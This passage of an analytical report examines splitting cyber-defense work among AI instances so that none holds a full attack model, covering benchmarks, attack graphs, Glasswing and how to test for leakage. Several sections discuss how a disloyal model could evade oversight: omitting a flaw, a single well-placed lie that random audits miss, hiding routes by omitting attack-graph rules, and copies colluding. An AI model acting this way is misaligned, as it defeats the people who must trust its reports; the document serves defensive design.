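The models in HiddenBench's original tests date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists in newer ones. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, included DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, in their tests. It scored 95.4% when given all the facts, but 43.1% when the facts were divided among agents that took turns speaking.

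Their remedy, published in August, adds a controller that manages the discussion. After each message, the agents report how likely they think each option is. The controller checks for disagreement, repetition, new evidence and early agreement with little support. It then takes one of four actions:

- It has an agent challenge the leading answer.
- It asks an agent that disagrees with the group to explain why.
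- It requests a fact that nobody has mentioned.
- It asks an agent that has said little to share its evidence.

A controller with simple fixed rules raised average accuracy across 12 models from 26% to 83%, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro reached 100%. Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the action that draws out quiet agents, so that action seems to matter a great deal.

In October, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the skill to the models themselves, in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to pick the option with the highest total. Agents earn rewards for messages that reduce their readers' *surprisal*, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct option given a reader's information. A message that raises *p* from 1/4 to 1/2 for two readers reduces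 surprisal by one bit for each. Agents also earn rewards for questions, based on how much a truthful reply would help.

Training the small model Qwen3-8B in this simple game raised its score from 64.2% to 75.0% on HiddenBench and from 63.5% to 68.9% on Liu and colleagues' tasks. These gains are not comparable with those from the controller, because the two teams report very different starting scores for the same model.

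Both remedies work by bringing private facts into a discussion that every agent can read. That is fine for an evacuation, but it defeats the purpose of compartments. Chen and colleagues' reward is almost the opposite of the leakage limit from the section on which pieces must not meet. For each reader, the reward grows with log(*p*₁/*p*₀), which is also a factor in Glukhov and colleagues' measure of leakage. If the correct answer is an attack route, messages that are more useful to the other instances also leak more.

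A designer could instead have the agents send their facts only to the controller. The agents would then not see each other's facts, but the controller would have the combined information.

### Following an intruder through security records

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on records much like those of a real company. They reproduced eight known attacks in a Microsoft cloud system belonging to a fictional ski business and collected 57 tables of logs. The agents searched these tables to answer 589 questions and received partial credit for facts they found along the way. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, scored 0.606 out of 1, while GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 0.293.

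One question describes a sign-in from an anonymous internet address and asks which account was involved in a suspicious email rule. GPT-4o answered it in several stages:

1. It looked up the address in the sign-in records and found a user's ID.
2. It used the ID to search the email records, which led to the ID of a message.
3. It searched the alert records for that message and found an alert.
4. It looked up the alert and found the account.

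Between these stages it got errors and empty results and had to change its searches. Nobody could have written the third search before seeing the result of the second.

If sign-ins, emails and alerts were in separate compartments, the investigator wouldn't need to read them all. It could send the user's ID to the email compartment and get back only the ID of the message. But the IDs would have to match across compartments. Giving each machine a different code name in every compartment hides the links in an attack route, but it would also stop this investigation the first time the investigator tried to use an ID from one compartment in another.

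One compromise is to replace each machine's real name with a code name that stays the same everywhere. Wu and colleagues protected personal data this way, replacing each real name or address with an invented one that was the same in every table, so searches still worked. An AI investigator could then trace an intrusion without seeing the machines' real names. It would still learn how the attack progressed, and it might guess from the machines' activity which one holds the backups.

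Seeing more records doesn't always help. In one test, GPT-4o scored 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with only raw logs, as when an attack sets off no alarm. The score was highest with alerts alone partly because the questions came from the alerts, but the result also suggests that an investigator can do better with fewer records if something has already picked out the right ones.

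*SecRespond* (2026) points to the same weakness in newer tests. The 23 models it tested examined disk copies from 10 machines that attackers had broken into. They reliably found the problems that alerts had exposed but struggled to find silent intrusions. No model found and repaired every problem on any machine.

Some attacks can't be seen in any single type of record. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web request that tries to read a server's password file. The application's log records the request, the server's audit log records that the command ran, and the network traffic contains the password records sent back. An instance with only the application's log couldn't tell whether the theft succeeded.

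Wang and colleagues assembled the related records for eight models and asked them how far each attack had progressed. The best model chose the correct answer from four options 44.4% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. So interpreting the records is difficult in itself, even after someone has gathered them.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models logs from 51 attacks and harmless situations. The models often reported harmless activity as an attack, although several did well at spotting stolen data. Compartments could make such false alarms more common, because an instance investigating a large data transfer from a server may not have the record showing that it was a scheduled backup.

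Better tools can help a good deal, as *SherAgent* showed, but its tree of findings joins the pieces in one place. None of these tests divided the records among instances, so nobody has measured how much compartments would hinder a real investigation.

### The intelligence before 11 September 2001

The 2004 report of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 describes pieces of intelligence that different people held and nobody put together. In early 2000 the CIA learned that two al-Qaeda members had been at a meeting in Malaysia, that one had an American visa, and that the other had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put them on a watchlist until late August 2001, and both took part in the attacks. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned about extremists training at flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who was taking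 flying lessons. The FBI didn't connect the two cases with each other or with that summer's warnings of a major attack.

The commission criticized the need-to-know rule for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and it wanted agencies to have incentives to share. The same criticism applies to the table of facts and roles in the section on writing briefs, which works only if the designer already knows what each role will need. That assumption is reasonable for a repairer but much less so for an investigator.

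Sharing information doesn't guarantee that anyone will make sense of it, though. After a man tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit on 25 December 2009, a White House review concluded that agencies had shared the relevant intelligence but analysts had failed to connect it. Wider sharing also exposes more information to a single disloyal or careless person. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, leaked about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the government had opened to more people after 2001.

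The commission also found that nobody had been in charge of the whole case. This suggests making somebody responsible for joining the pieces and giving them access to what they need, which is a more limited remedy than letting everyone see everything.

### What better models can and cannot fix

Part of the difficulty will probably shrink, because future instances are likely to be much better at noticing that information is missing and asking for it. HiddenBench's agents reasoned well once the facts were shared, and a few rules about who should speak raised DeepSeek-v4-Pro to a perfect score. The best scores on Wu and colleagues' questions doubled in 18 months.

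Nobody will know in advance which facts belong together, however good the models become. Ten compartments with 100 records each contain 450,000 pairs of records from different compartments. A program can check every pair for a connection that somebody has specified, such as the same account name, but not for a kind of connection that nobody has thought of. An instance might think of one, but it would normally need to see records from both compartments first. As instances get better at making such connections, they can also learn more from whatever the designer lets them see.

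A designer can at least release records gradually. The investigator would start with one alert, and each compartment would release only records from around the same time that mention the same machine, account or address. Each further request would have to cite something the investigator had already found. A successful investigator would learn how one intrusion happened without learning every weakness in the network. In Ireland, a program that compared suspicious accounts and addresses across hospitals might have connected the two hospitals' alerts before the ransomware ran.

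This would work poorly against an intruder who keeps changing accounts and addresses, since the records would have little in common. A disloyal investigator could also invent reasons to see more. Somebody has to judge each request, and to do that well they need to understand the case about as fully as the investigator does.

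## Choosing who or what holds the joined picture

An *integrator* is a person, AI instance or ordinary program that receives pieces from several compartments and combines them into one account of the threat, the *joined picture*. Whoever judges an investigator's requests or chooses the small hospital's first repair is acting as an integrator. When the work needs one, the designer can still choose what kind to use, what it sees and what it may pass on.

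### Four possible integrators

| Integrator | What it sees | What the operator trusts it with | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | Whatever the compartments send, and anything the analyst asks for | The attack model, permanently | Hours or days | A backlog or a missed connection |
| AI instance under stronger assurances | The same | The attack model, until the case closes | Minutes | Wrong aims, or capture by hostile text |
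| Short-lived AI instance with a fixed form of answer | All the pieces for one question | An honest answer | Minutes | A wrong answer that looks valid |
| Attack-graph program | Facts in a fixed format | Its result, which also means trusting whoever wrote and runs it | Seconds | Missing a route that no rule describes |

Employers have long experience vetting human analysts, but people work slowly. Anthropic has run into this limit in its search for flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, its Claude models had reported 37,966 possible flaws, and six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step" on its public dashboard, and says it lacks the capacity to report some flaws that reviewers have already confirmed. These reviewers judge flaws one at a time, and an analyst who had to combine them into attack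 routes would probably be slower.

An AI instance could read the same material in minutes. It would probably do better than a group of instances discussing their pieces, since groups in the tests of scattered facts did much worse than a single agent that had all the facts. Some software-repair systems already give all the findings to one AI aggregator. Stronger assurances for an integrator could mean more testing before use, a person who reads everything it writes, and no permission to change anything on the network.

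A designer can also limit what the integrator passes on. A short-lived instance could receive all five of the hospital's weaknesses, name the one to repair first, and then lose its context. That answer is too short to describe the attack routes, but the instance could still deliberately name the wrong weakness. A program can catch this by checking whether repairing the chosen weakness protects the backups.

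An instance that has to choose among five weaknesses also can't report that the intruder came in through a supplier. It should have a sixth option, "none of these", which sends the case to a person.

### How an attack-graph program finds a route

An attack-graph program works out which sequences of steps could take an attacker through a network. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, described one that researchers still build on. It uses Datalog, a simple logic language with two kinds of statement. A *fact* describes this network, such as "the web server may contact the file server". A *rule* has the form

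*L*₀ :- *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ

and means that *L*₀ is true if *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are all true. MulVAL's rules describe general methods of attack and don't mention any particular machine or flaw.

In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, a web server and a file server each have a flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely. The program starts from these facts and applies its rules repeatedly:

1. The firewall lets anyone on the internet reach the web server. One rule states that an attacker who can reach a program with such a flaw can run code on its machine. The program adds a new fact, that the attacker controls the web server.
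2. The web server may contact the file server, so the same rule gives the attacker control of that machine too.
3. A workstation runs programs stored on the file server. Under another rule, an attacker who can alter a program gains the privileges of whoever runs it, so the attacker gets into the workstation.
4. The workstation holds a confidential project plan. The hospital's equivalent would be the backups. The program compares this access with the administrator's list of who may read what, and reports a violation.

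The program can also print the chain of facts and rules behind each violation, which is a complete attack route. Ou and colleagues then moved the web pages to the web server, blocked traffic from the outer part of the network to the inner part, and reran the analysis to confirm that the violations were gone.

MulVAL is fast because it assumes that an attacker never loses access already gained. Once MulVAL derives a fact, it never has to withdraw or recalculate that fact, and the number of possible facts grows only polynomially with the size of the network. On a 2005 computer, the reasoning took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000.

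Ou and colleagues also tried it on a real network with about 700 users. A workstation had four known flaws, but only one let an outsider in, and the administrators repaired it. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, which only trusted users had, so those repairs could wait and the machines didn't have to restart. The hospital's three separate instances couldn't do this kind of ranking.

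The design suits compartments well. A scanner on each machine collects only that machine's facts, and a separate computer does the reasoning. Whoever writes the rules needs to know attack techniques, which a capable model already knows, but no facts about the hospital. Only the reasoning program combines the techniques with those facts, and it has no aims of its own. But it produces the attack model, so anyone who can read its full output holds the joined picture. The operator could instead have it print only "repair weakness 1".

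Its main weakness is that it can't find a route that depends on a missing rule. The original rules covered 84% of the 202 catalogued Red Hat Linux flaws and left out those that only leak or alter data. Researchers have since written rules for other kinds of attack, as in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025), but experts have usually had to write them by hand.

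Recent work tries to automate this. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) turns written reports of real attacks into Datalog-style rules. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) aims to shorten the delay between a flaw's announcement and a usable rule for it. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) keeps MulVAL's reasoning engine and automates graph construction, but leaves measuring the accuracy of the generated security rules to future work.

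If an AI writes the rules, it could hide a whole class of routes by omitting a rule. People can check for a missing rule more easily than they can check an AI's judgment about a network. MulVAL's original rules took up 393 lines. Such rules contain no facts about the hospital, so outside experts can review them too.

### What the hospital gains if one AI still knows everything

A program can't answer every question, so some defensive work will need an AI integrator. Compartments then reduce the number of instances that hold an attack model, but at least one still does. How much this helps depends on whether the danger comes from outsiders or from the AI's own aims.

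Suppose the hospital uses ten instances, and hostile text has a 1% chance of capturing each one in a given month, independently of the others. If all ten hold the attack routes, the chance that an attacker captures at least one instance that holds them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If only the integrator holds the routes, the chance is 1%. It should be lower if the integrator reads only machine names and statuses, while other instances open the emails and web pages.

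The calculation is very different for wrong aims. If the ten instances run on one model and that model is disloyal, the integrator is disloyal too. The integrator could do as much harm as an undivided system, so by the rule that *p* must be no larger than *T*/*H*, it needs equally strong assurances. The fifth step of the argument for compartments, that weaker assurances might be enough, holds for the other nine instances but not for the integrator.

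An operator with an AI that meets the stricter standard could give it the whole job. Compartments would still reduce the risk of capture, and they would save money if the trusted AI is slow or expensive. An operator without such an AI must use a person or a program as the integrator, or restrict an AI integrator until it can do much less harm.

Such restrictions are more practical with only one integrator. One person can read everything a single instance writes, but probably not everything ten write. The integrator also doesn't need to make the repairs it recommends, so the operator can deny it any access to the hospital's machines. These measures lower *H* directly. Without them, and with the same model in every compartment, dividing the work gives little protection against a disloyal AI.

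### Misleading an integrator through its summaries

An integrator that reads only short reports is harder to capture but easier to mislead. If the instance responsible for weakness 1 reports that the upload page is off when it is still on, the integrator will conclude that both routes are closed. An integrator that could inspect the web server would notice the error.

Reports can mislead an integrator even when their source is loyal. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares how Claude and open-source maintainers rated the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An integrator that saw only Claude's ratings would have treated almost all of the flaws as urgent.

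Random checks are likely to catch an instance that lies often, but not one that tells a single well-placed lie. If the operator compares a random 10% of reports with the original records, an instance that lies 20 times has an 88% chance of being caught. An instance that lies once has a 10% chance, even though that lie can hide the key weakness.

MulVAL offers a better defense for some reports. It can add an imaginary flaw to each kind of program in turn and check whether this would open a route for an attacker. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of program, Ou and colleagues tested all the imaginary flaws individually in 12 seconds and every pair in 273 seconds. If the network stays safe with any one flaw added, hiding one flaw can't create a false sense of security. Otherwise, the operator knows which reports need a second check. The test doesn't cover a false report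 about which machines can contact each other.

### Drexler's case for dividing the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that AI can perform a full range of tasks through many bounded services, without one general agent that plans and acts by itself. Part of his case is close to the need-to-know principle. He argues that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. He accepts that a capable system can infer more than it was told, but says this inference has limits.

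Drexler also argues that designers can prevent AI systems from colluding. Collusion is harder among many different systems with separate roles, especially if one defector can spoil the plan, than among a few similar systems that share a history and can watch each other's decisions. He suggests having several systems propose answers and others criticize them. The systems would keep no memory between problems and normally receive only information relevant to their task, much like the short-lived integrator.

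In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler applies this to large language models. Some models propose plans, others compare and criticize them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a budget and a deadline. People set the goals and revise the plans. He adds that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", because equally capable models could fill every role.

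Dividing roles is therefore different from dividing knowledge. In Drexler's open agency, safety comes largely from plans that people and other AIs can read and criticize, whereas compartments rely on most instances not seeing the plan. If the hospital adds three critics to check the integrator's choice of repair, and each sees both attack routes, four instances hold the attack model instead of one. The critics may be worth adding to protect against a disloyal integrator, but they give outsiders more targets.

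Drexler also recognizes that some tasks need broad, integrated knowledge. His example is a translation system, which may need to understand history, sports and chemistry but only turns one text into another. Similarly, an operator can let an integrator know a great deal but restrict its answers to a fixed form.

### Soares's objection and the replies

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2022 that dividing AI into services fails in one of two ways. Either the services are too weak to matter because they lack what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". His larger worry is that an AI's abilities may suddenly improve across many fields while its good behavior fails to carry over. He warns that the imaginary Drexler he argues with may misrepresent the real one.

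For much defensive work, the first half of the objection doesn't hold. A program like MulVAL has no general intelligence, yet it can pick out the one flaw that matters on a workstation. An instance that updates antivirus software is useful too. Soares was thinking of much larger tasks, such as using AI to end the danger from AI. Drexler's proposal also doesn't require the parts to be weak.

The second half describes an AI integrator well. It has to understand how an attack works, and if it is disloyal, the designer still faces most of the original problem. Drexler answers that a capable part can be safe in the right structure, because independent critics can expose its deceptions. This is less convincing when the critics are copies of the same model, since he lists that kind of similarity as making collusion easier. The critics must also be able to recognize a bad answer without relying on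 the integrator's account of the facts.

Another reply is to accept one highly capable part and have a program check its plans against an exact specification. In the hospital, the specification could be that no route to the backups remains after the repair. Even a very clever integrator then couldn't get a useless repair past the check, provided that the facts and rules were right. But nobody knows how to write such a specification for a question such as "who is behind this intrusion?"

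Soares also expects undivided systems to advance faster and cause a catastrophe before the divided ones can prevent it. Cybersecurity has a smaller version of this problem, since attackers have no reason to use compartments. If separation slows defenders down, attackers may find flaws first.

### One fully informed model with restricted users

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly let one model do both attack and defense work and restricted who can use it, instead of using compartments.

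On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 organizations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their code. The model can carry out a complete attack. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that it was the first to finish both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic said it restricted the model because no company had safeguards good enough to prevent misuse after a general release. A separate program gives vetted security professionals access to models without some of the usual restrictions.

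OpenAI admits far more people to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began in February and grew in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Members prove their identity, and those in the highest tiers get a model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI may limit these models where it can't see how people use them, for example when a customer's data is not stored.

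Later that month, OpenAI opened the program to vetted officials at every level of US government (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the company shouldn't be the only one to decide who gets access. OpenAI now offers tools to trusted defenders under the name Daybreak. In September it offered defenders $1 billion in credits (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*) and extended access to Ukraine for protecting civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month.

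### What these programs have found and fixed

Both approaches have produced results. Techzine reports that Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in version 148. By April, OpenAI's Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. Nobody has tested how many of these flaws a compartmented system would have found.

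The record is less impressive for the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. Its dashboard gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one, gives a lower figure for repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while 217 counts only entries with the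 status "fixed". Neither figure includes the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes the trend more harshly. Between 8 September and 2 November, the total rose by 11,813 findings, but the ledger gained only 15 repairs. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, so it has some interest in the comparison. But its central criticism matches Anthropic's own account that people can't review and repair flaws as fast as models find them.

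This backlog is also a joined picture. Subtracting the 629 known repairs from the 5,087 reports leaves 4,458 that may describe open flaws, although some are probably false alarms. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew (*Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly*, 2026) that the project was creating a database that would be "a big target" for governments and criminals.

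Anthropic compartmentalizes what it publishes. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, the ledger shows only a date and a hash of the finding. The project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure period ends, when anyone can check the published details against the hash. This keeps the list from outsiders, but whoever runs the database still has the full list.

### Malicious users and misaligned models

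Restricting who can use the model protects mainly against people who would ask it to help with an attack. Identity checks make it harder for these people to get access and easier to trace them afterwards. The checks are weaker against a criminal who steals a trusted user's account or an employee who abuses one.

Checking users reveals nothing about the model's aims. A misaligned model would have the same harmful knowledge whether it worked for Mozilla or a criminal. It could omit the most dangerous flaw from its report, or propose a repair that leaves another way in. Anthropic's reviewers confirmed that 94.2% of the findings they examined were real, but this figure excludes any flaws that a model found and didn't report.

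If a model concealed a flaw, other people or tools might still find it, though not necessarily before an attacker did. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, and some of these are probably flaws that somebody else had found independently.

Compartments have roughly the opposite strengths. They can limit what a disloyal instance learns, but a malicious user who controls several compartments can combine their answers. A defender can use both methods. Glasswing's partners could do so fairly easily by giving each instance the code for only one product.

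## Testing whether the separation holds

A Glasswing partner that gave each instance the code for only one product would still have to check that no instance could work out the rest. Four tests can check this. Each takes more resources than the one before, so it makes sense to run them in order and fix any failure before going on. The tester has to know the attack routes to mark the answers, so this should be a person or an AI that the operator already trusts with the combined information.

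### Auditing what each instance received

The tester first repeats the designer's check of each brief against the table of facts and roles. A brief passes only if it has no omissions or leaks, as in Sun and colleagues' scoring, and no forbidden combination.

An instance reads more than its brief. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent's appointment confirmation leaked nothing, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The audit therefore has to cover every message, tool result and shared note in an instance's log.

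Facts also spread further as a system gains agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios in which no agent was malicious or under attack. When they added agents to an original pair, private facts reached the newcomers at a rate of up to 52.2%, depending on who reported to whom. They then tried a filter that checks whether a message's recipient is allowed to have each fact in it. This filter let through 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% for one that removed every private fact it detected. Both stopped about the same share of forbidden disclosures, but the first still let through roughly 29% of them, nearly always because it had failed to recognize the fact.

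El Yagoubi and colleagues' detection method includes canaries, which are unique invented values planted in the data. The hospital could add a nonexistent machine to one compartment's records and search every other compartment's logs for its name. This catches copied text but not paraphrases, so someone still has to read a sample of the logs.

### Asking an instance for the missing pieces

Next, the tester gives an instance its real brief and asks for what the designer withheld, including the missing steps, the links between them and the whole route. The instance passes if its success rate stays below a ceiling for every sensitive answer and exceeds the unbriefed baseline by no more than an agreed amount.

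Suppose the small hospital keeps its ceiling of 50% and lets a brief add at most 5 percentage points. Adding invented results for a briefed instance to the earlier baseline gives:

| Question | Without a brief | With a brief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine can write to the file server? | 40% | 55% | Fails on both conditions, so the designer rewrites the brief |
| Which account opens the backups? | 1% | 3% | Passes |
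| Can an outsider reach the web server? | 90% | 92% | Over the ceiling even without a brief, so rewriting it can't help |

The wording of the questions affects the result. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader who sees only the web searches of an AI agent that has access to a company's private documents. The reader might guess what the agent is researching, answer specific questions about the documents, or state private facts without prompting. Gurung and colleagues note that specific questions slightly overstate the leakage, because they point the reader toward connections it might not have noticed. The tester can ask both specific and open-ended questions, using a fresh instance for each kind. I would apply the pass condition to the specific questions, since a disloyal instance may think of them itself.

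### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a briefed instance fails to reconstruct the route in 100 independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 3% at 95% confidence. The upper limit after *n* clean trials is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

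Even 0.1% is high for an operator with many instances. In a fleet of 1,000 independent instances, the chance that at least one reconstructs the route is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To get this below 5%, the rate per instance has to be about 0.005%, and demonstrating that would take some 58,000 clean trials.

### Copies that fail together

Both figures assume independence, but copies that share weights tend to make the same guess from the same brief.

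For the fleet, imagine that the average rate of 0.1% arises because one kind of brief in a thousand gives the route away to every copy that reads it. The outcome then depends on how many kinds of brief the fleet uses:

| Fleet of 1,000 instances | Chance that any instance reconstructs the route | How many then do so |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten kinds of brief, 100 instances on each | 1% | Usually 100 |
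| One kind of brief | 0.1% | All 1,000 |

Every row has an average of one failing instance. Correlation makes failures rarer, but each one involves more instances. This is better if a single instance could do all the damage by itself, but much worse if the operator relies on other copies to notice the failure.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give an example with two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one belief is wrong 36% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. If the errors always coincide, both figures are 20%. They also measured how often three copies of a model all misjudged the same teammate in a cooperative task. Individual copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong 11% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, but all three copies were wrong together 9% of the time, compared with 16%. If Opus 5.5's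 errors had been independent, all three copies would have been wrong together about 0.15% of the time. If copies checking each other for leaks behave similarly, a second and third checker add little.

The effect on the 100 trials depends on what the tester varied. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a model's answers to one fixed question are practically independent of each other, but copies of the model tend to go wrong on the same questions. So 100 trials with one brief support the 3% limit for that brief.

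They reveal very little about the hospital's other briefs. At the correlation the study measured, 100 answers to one question give little more information than one independent answer, and a single clean trial only rules out rates above 95%. The correlation may be lower for attack routes than for numerical estimates, but a tester who wants to rule out rates above 3% across all the briefs should still try about 100 different briefs rather than one brief 100 times.

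### Pooling the outputs

The tests so far examine one compartment at a time, which isn't enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that a chain of agents can leak substantially even when each agent keeps to its own privacy limit. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, identifies leakage through combination as the kind that checks on individual steps address least.

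In an example from Gurung and colleagues, an agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market, then runs a search on a different subject that includes the figure 15%. Anyone who reads all three searches can infer that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

To test for this, the tester gives a model the outputs of several compartments and asks it to rebuild the route. The model should be the strongest available, because an attacker may use one. The design passes if the outputs of any group of compartments that an attacker might plausibly capture together raise the model's success rate by no more than the agreed amount. Ten compartments make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the tester can automate the test and run it on all of them.

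Testers should pool the agents' messages and shared notes as well as their final answers. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios on five older models, and private data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs, in messages between agents in 68.8%, and in shared memory in 46.7%. A tester who pooled only the final answers would have missed the leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about three fifths of the runs that leaked.

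### Facts divided among agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) ran the most direct experiment on dividing facts, reported in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold a table that is harmless on its own. In one, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has a list of purchases and the third has insurance claims. Together, the tables show that John has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, so he is probably worried about his heart. The scenarios also include legitimate questions that need several tables, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

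The attacker, Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan of whom to ask for what. It asked one question at a time, and the agents could answer or refuse. Patil and colleagues compared six defenses:

- *Step-by-step reasoning*: the agent thinks about the request using only its own table.
- *Listed combinations*: it also receives a list of the combinations that are sensitive.
- *Question history*: it also sees the earlier questions.
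- *Theory of mind*: it also estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out.
- *Self-voting*: one agent decides several times and refuses if any of its decisions is a refusal.
- *Group vote*: the agents share their histories with the questioner, and any of them can veto an answer.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful questions on which the attacker failed. The second is the percentage of legitimate questions that succeeded.

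| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Listed combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Question history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Group vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

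With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen and Gemini didn't distinguish harmful questions from legitimate ones at all. With Qwen, both kinds succeeded 68.9% of the time. GPT-5 did distinguish them, and it could also use the question history, which didn't help Qwen.

Estimating the questioner's aims (theory of mind) blocked most leaks but lowered Qwen's and Gemini's scores on legitimate questions by 12 to 13 points. The group vote avoided this loss. In one scenario, the attacker wanted to know who had taken company-paid flights to Honolulu. Agents using theory of mind refused everything after the flight records, while the group also released the payment records and then stopped. GPT-5's score on legitimate questions hardly changed under any defense, so stronger models may lose less. The best combination in the table, Gemini with a group vote, handled both the harmful question and its legitimate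 counterpart correctly in only 61.8% of pairs.

Training may reduce leakage more than instructions do. Gurung and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct research and penalized it for searches that revealed information. Leakage fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Rewarding accuracy alone increased leakage.

### From private facts to attack routes

Patil and colleagues' central result is that capable agents will reveal sensitive information one harmless piece at a time unless something tracks what the pieces add up to. This result should apply to threat knowledge too, though their percentages probably won't.

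A privacy test is likely to understate the danger, for two reasons. The steps of an attack follow familiar patterns, so a reader can fill in a gap, whereas a model can't infer an arbitrary private fact, such as what John bought, from medical knowledge. Patil and colleagues also count the attacker as having failed unless it reaches the full conclusion, but someone with two of a route's three steps may not need the third. But their attacker started with a correct plan, and working out the plan is much of the difficulty in attacking a hospital, so a weaker reader would do worse than theirs did.

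The defenses transfer badly to the hospital, partly because five of the six tell every agent which combinations are sensitive. The instance updating the antivirus software would learn that the upload page, the file server and the backup account are dangerous together, which outlines the attack route. The group vote also shows each agent what the others were asked and how they answered. An ordinary program could hold the list of combinations and the history instead, as in the Chinese Wall, but it would recognize only the combinations somebody had listed.

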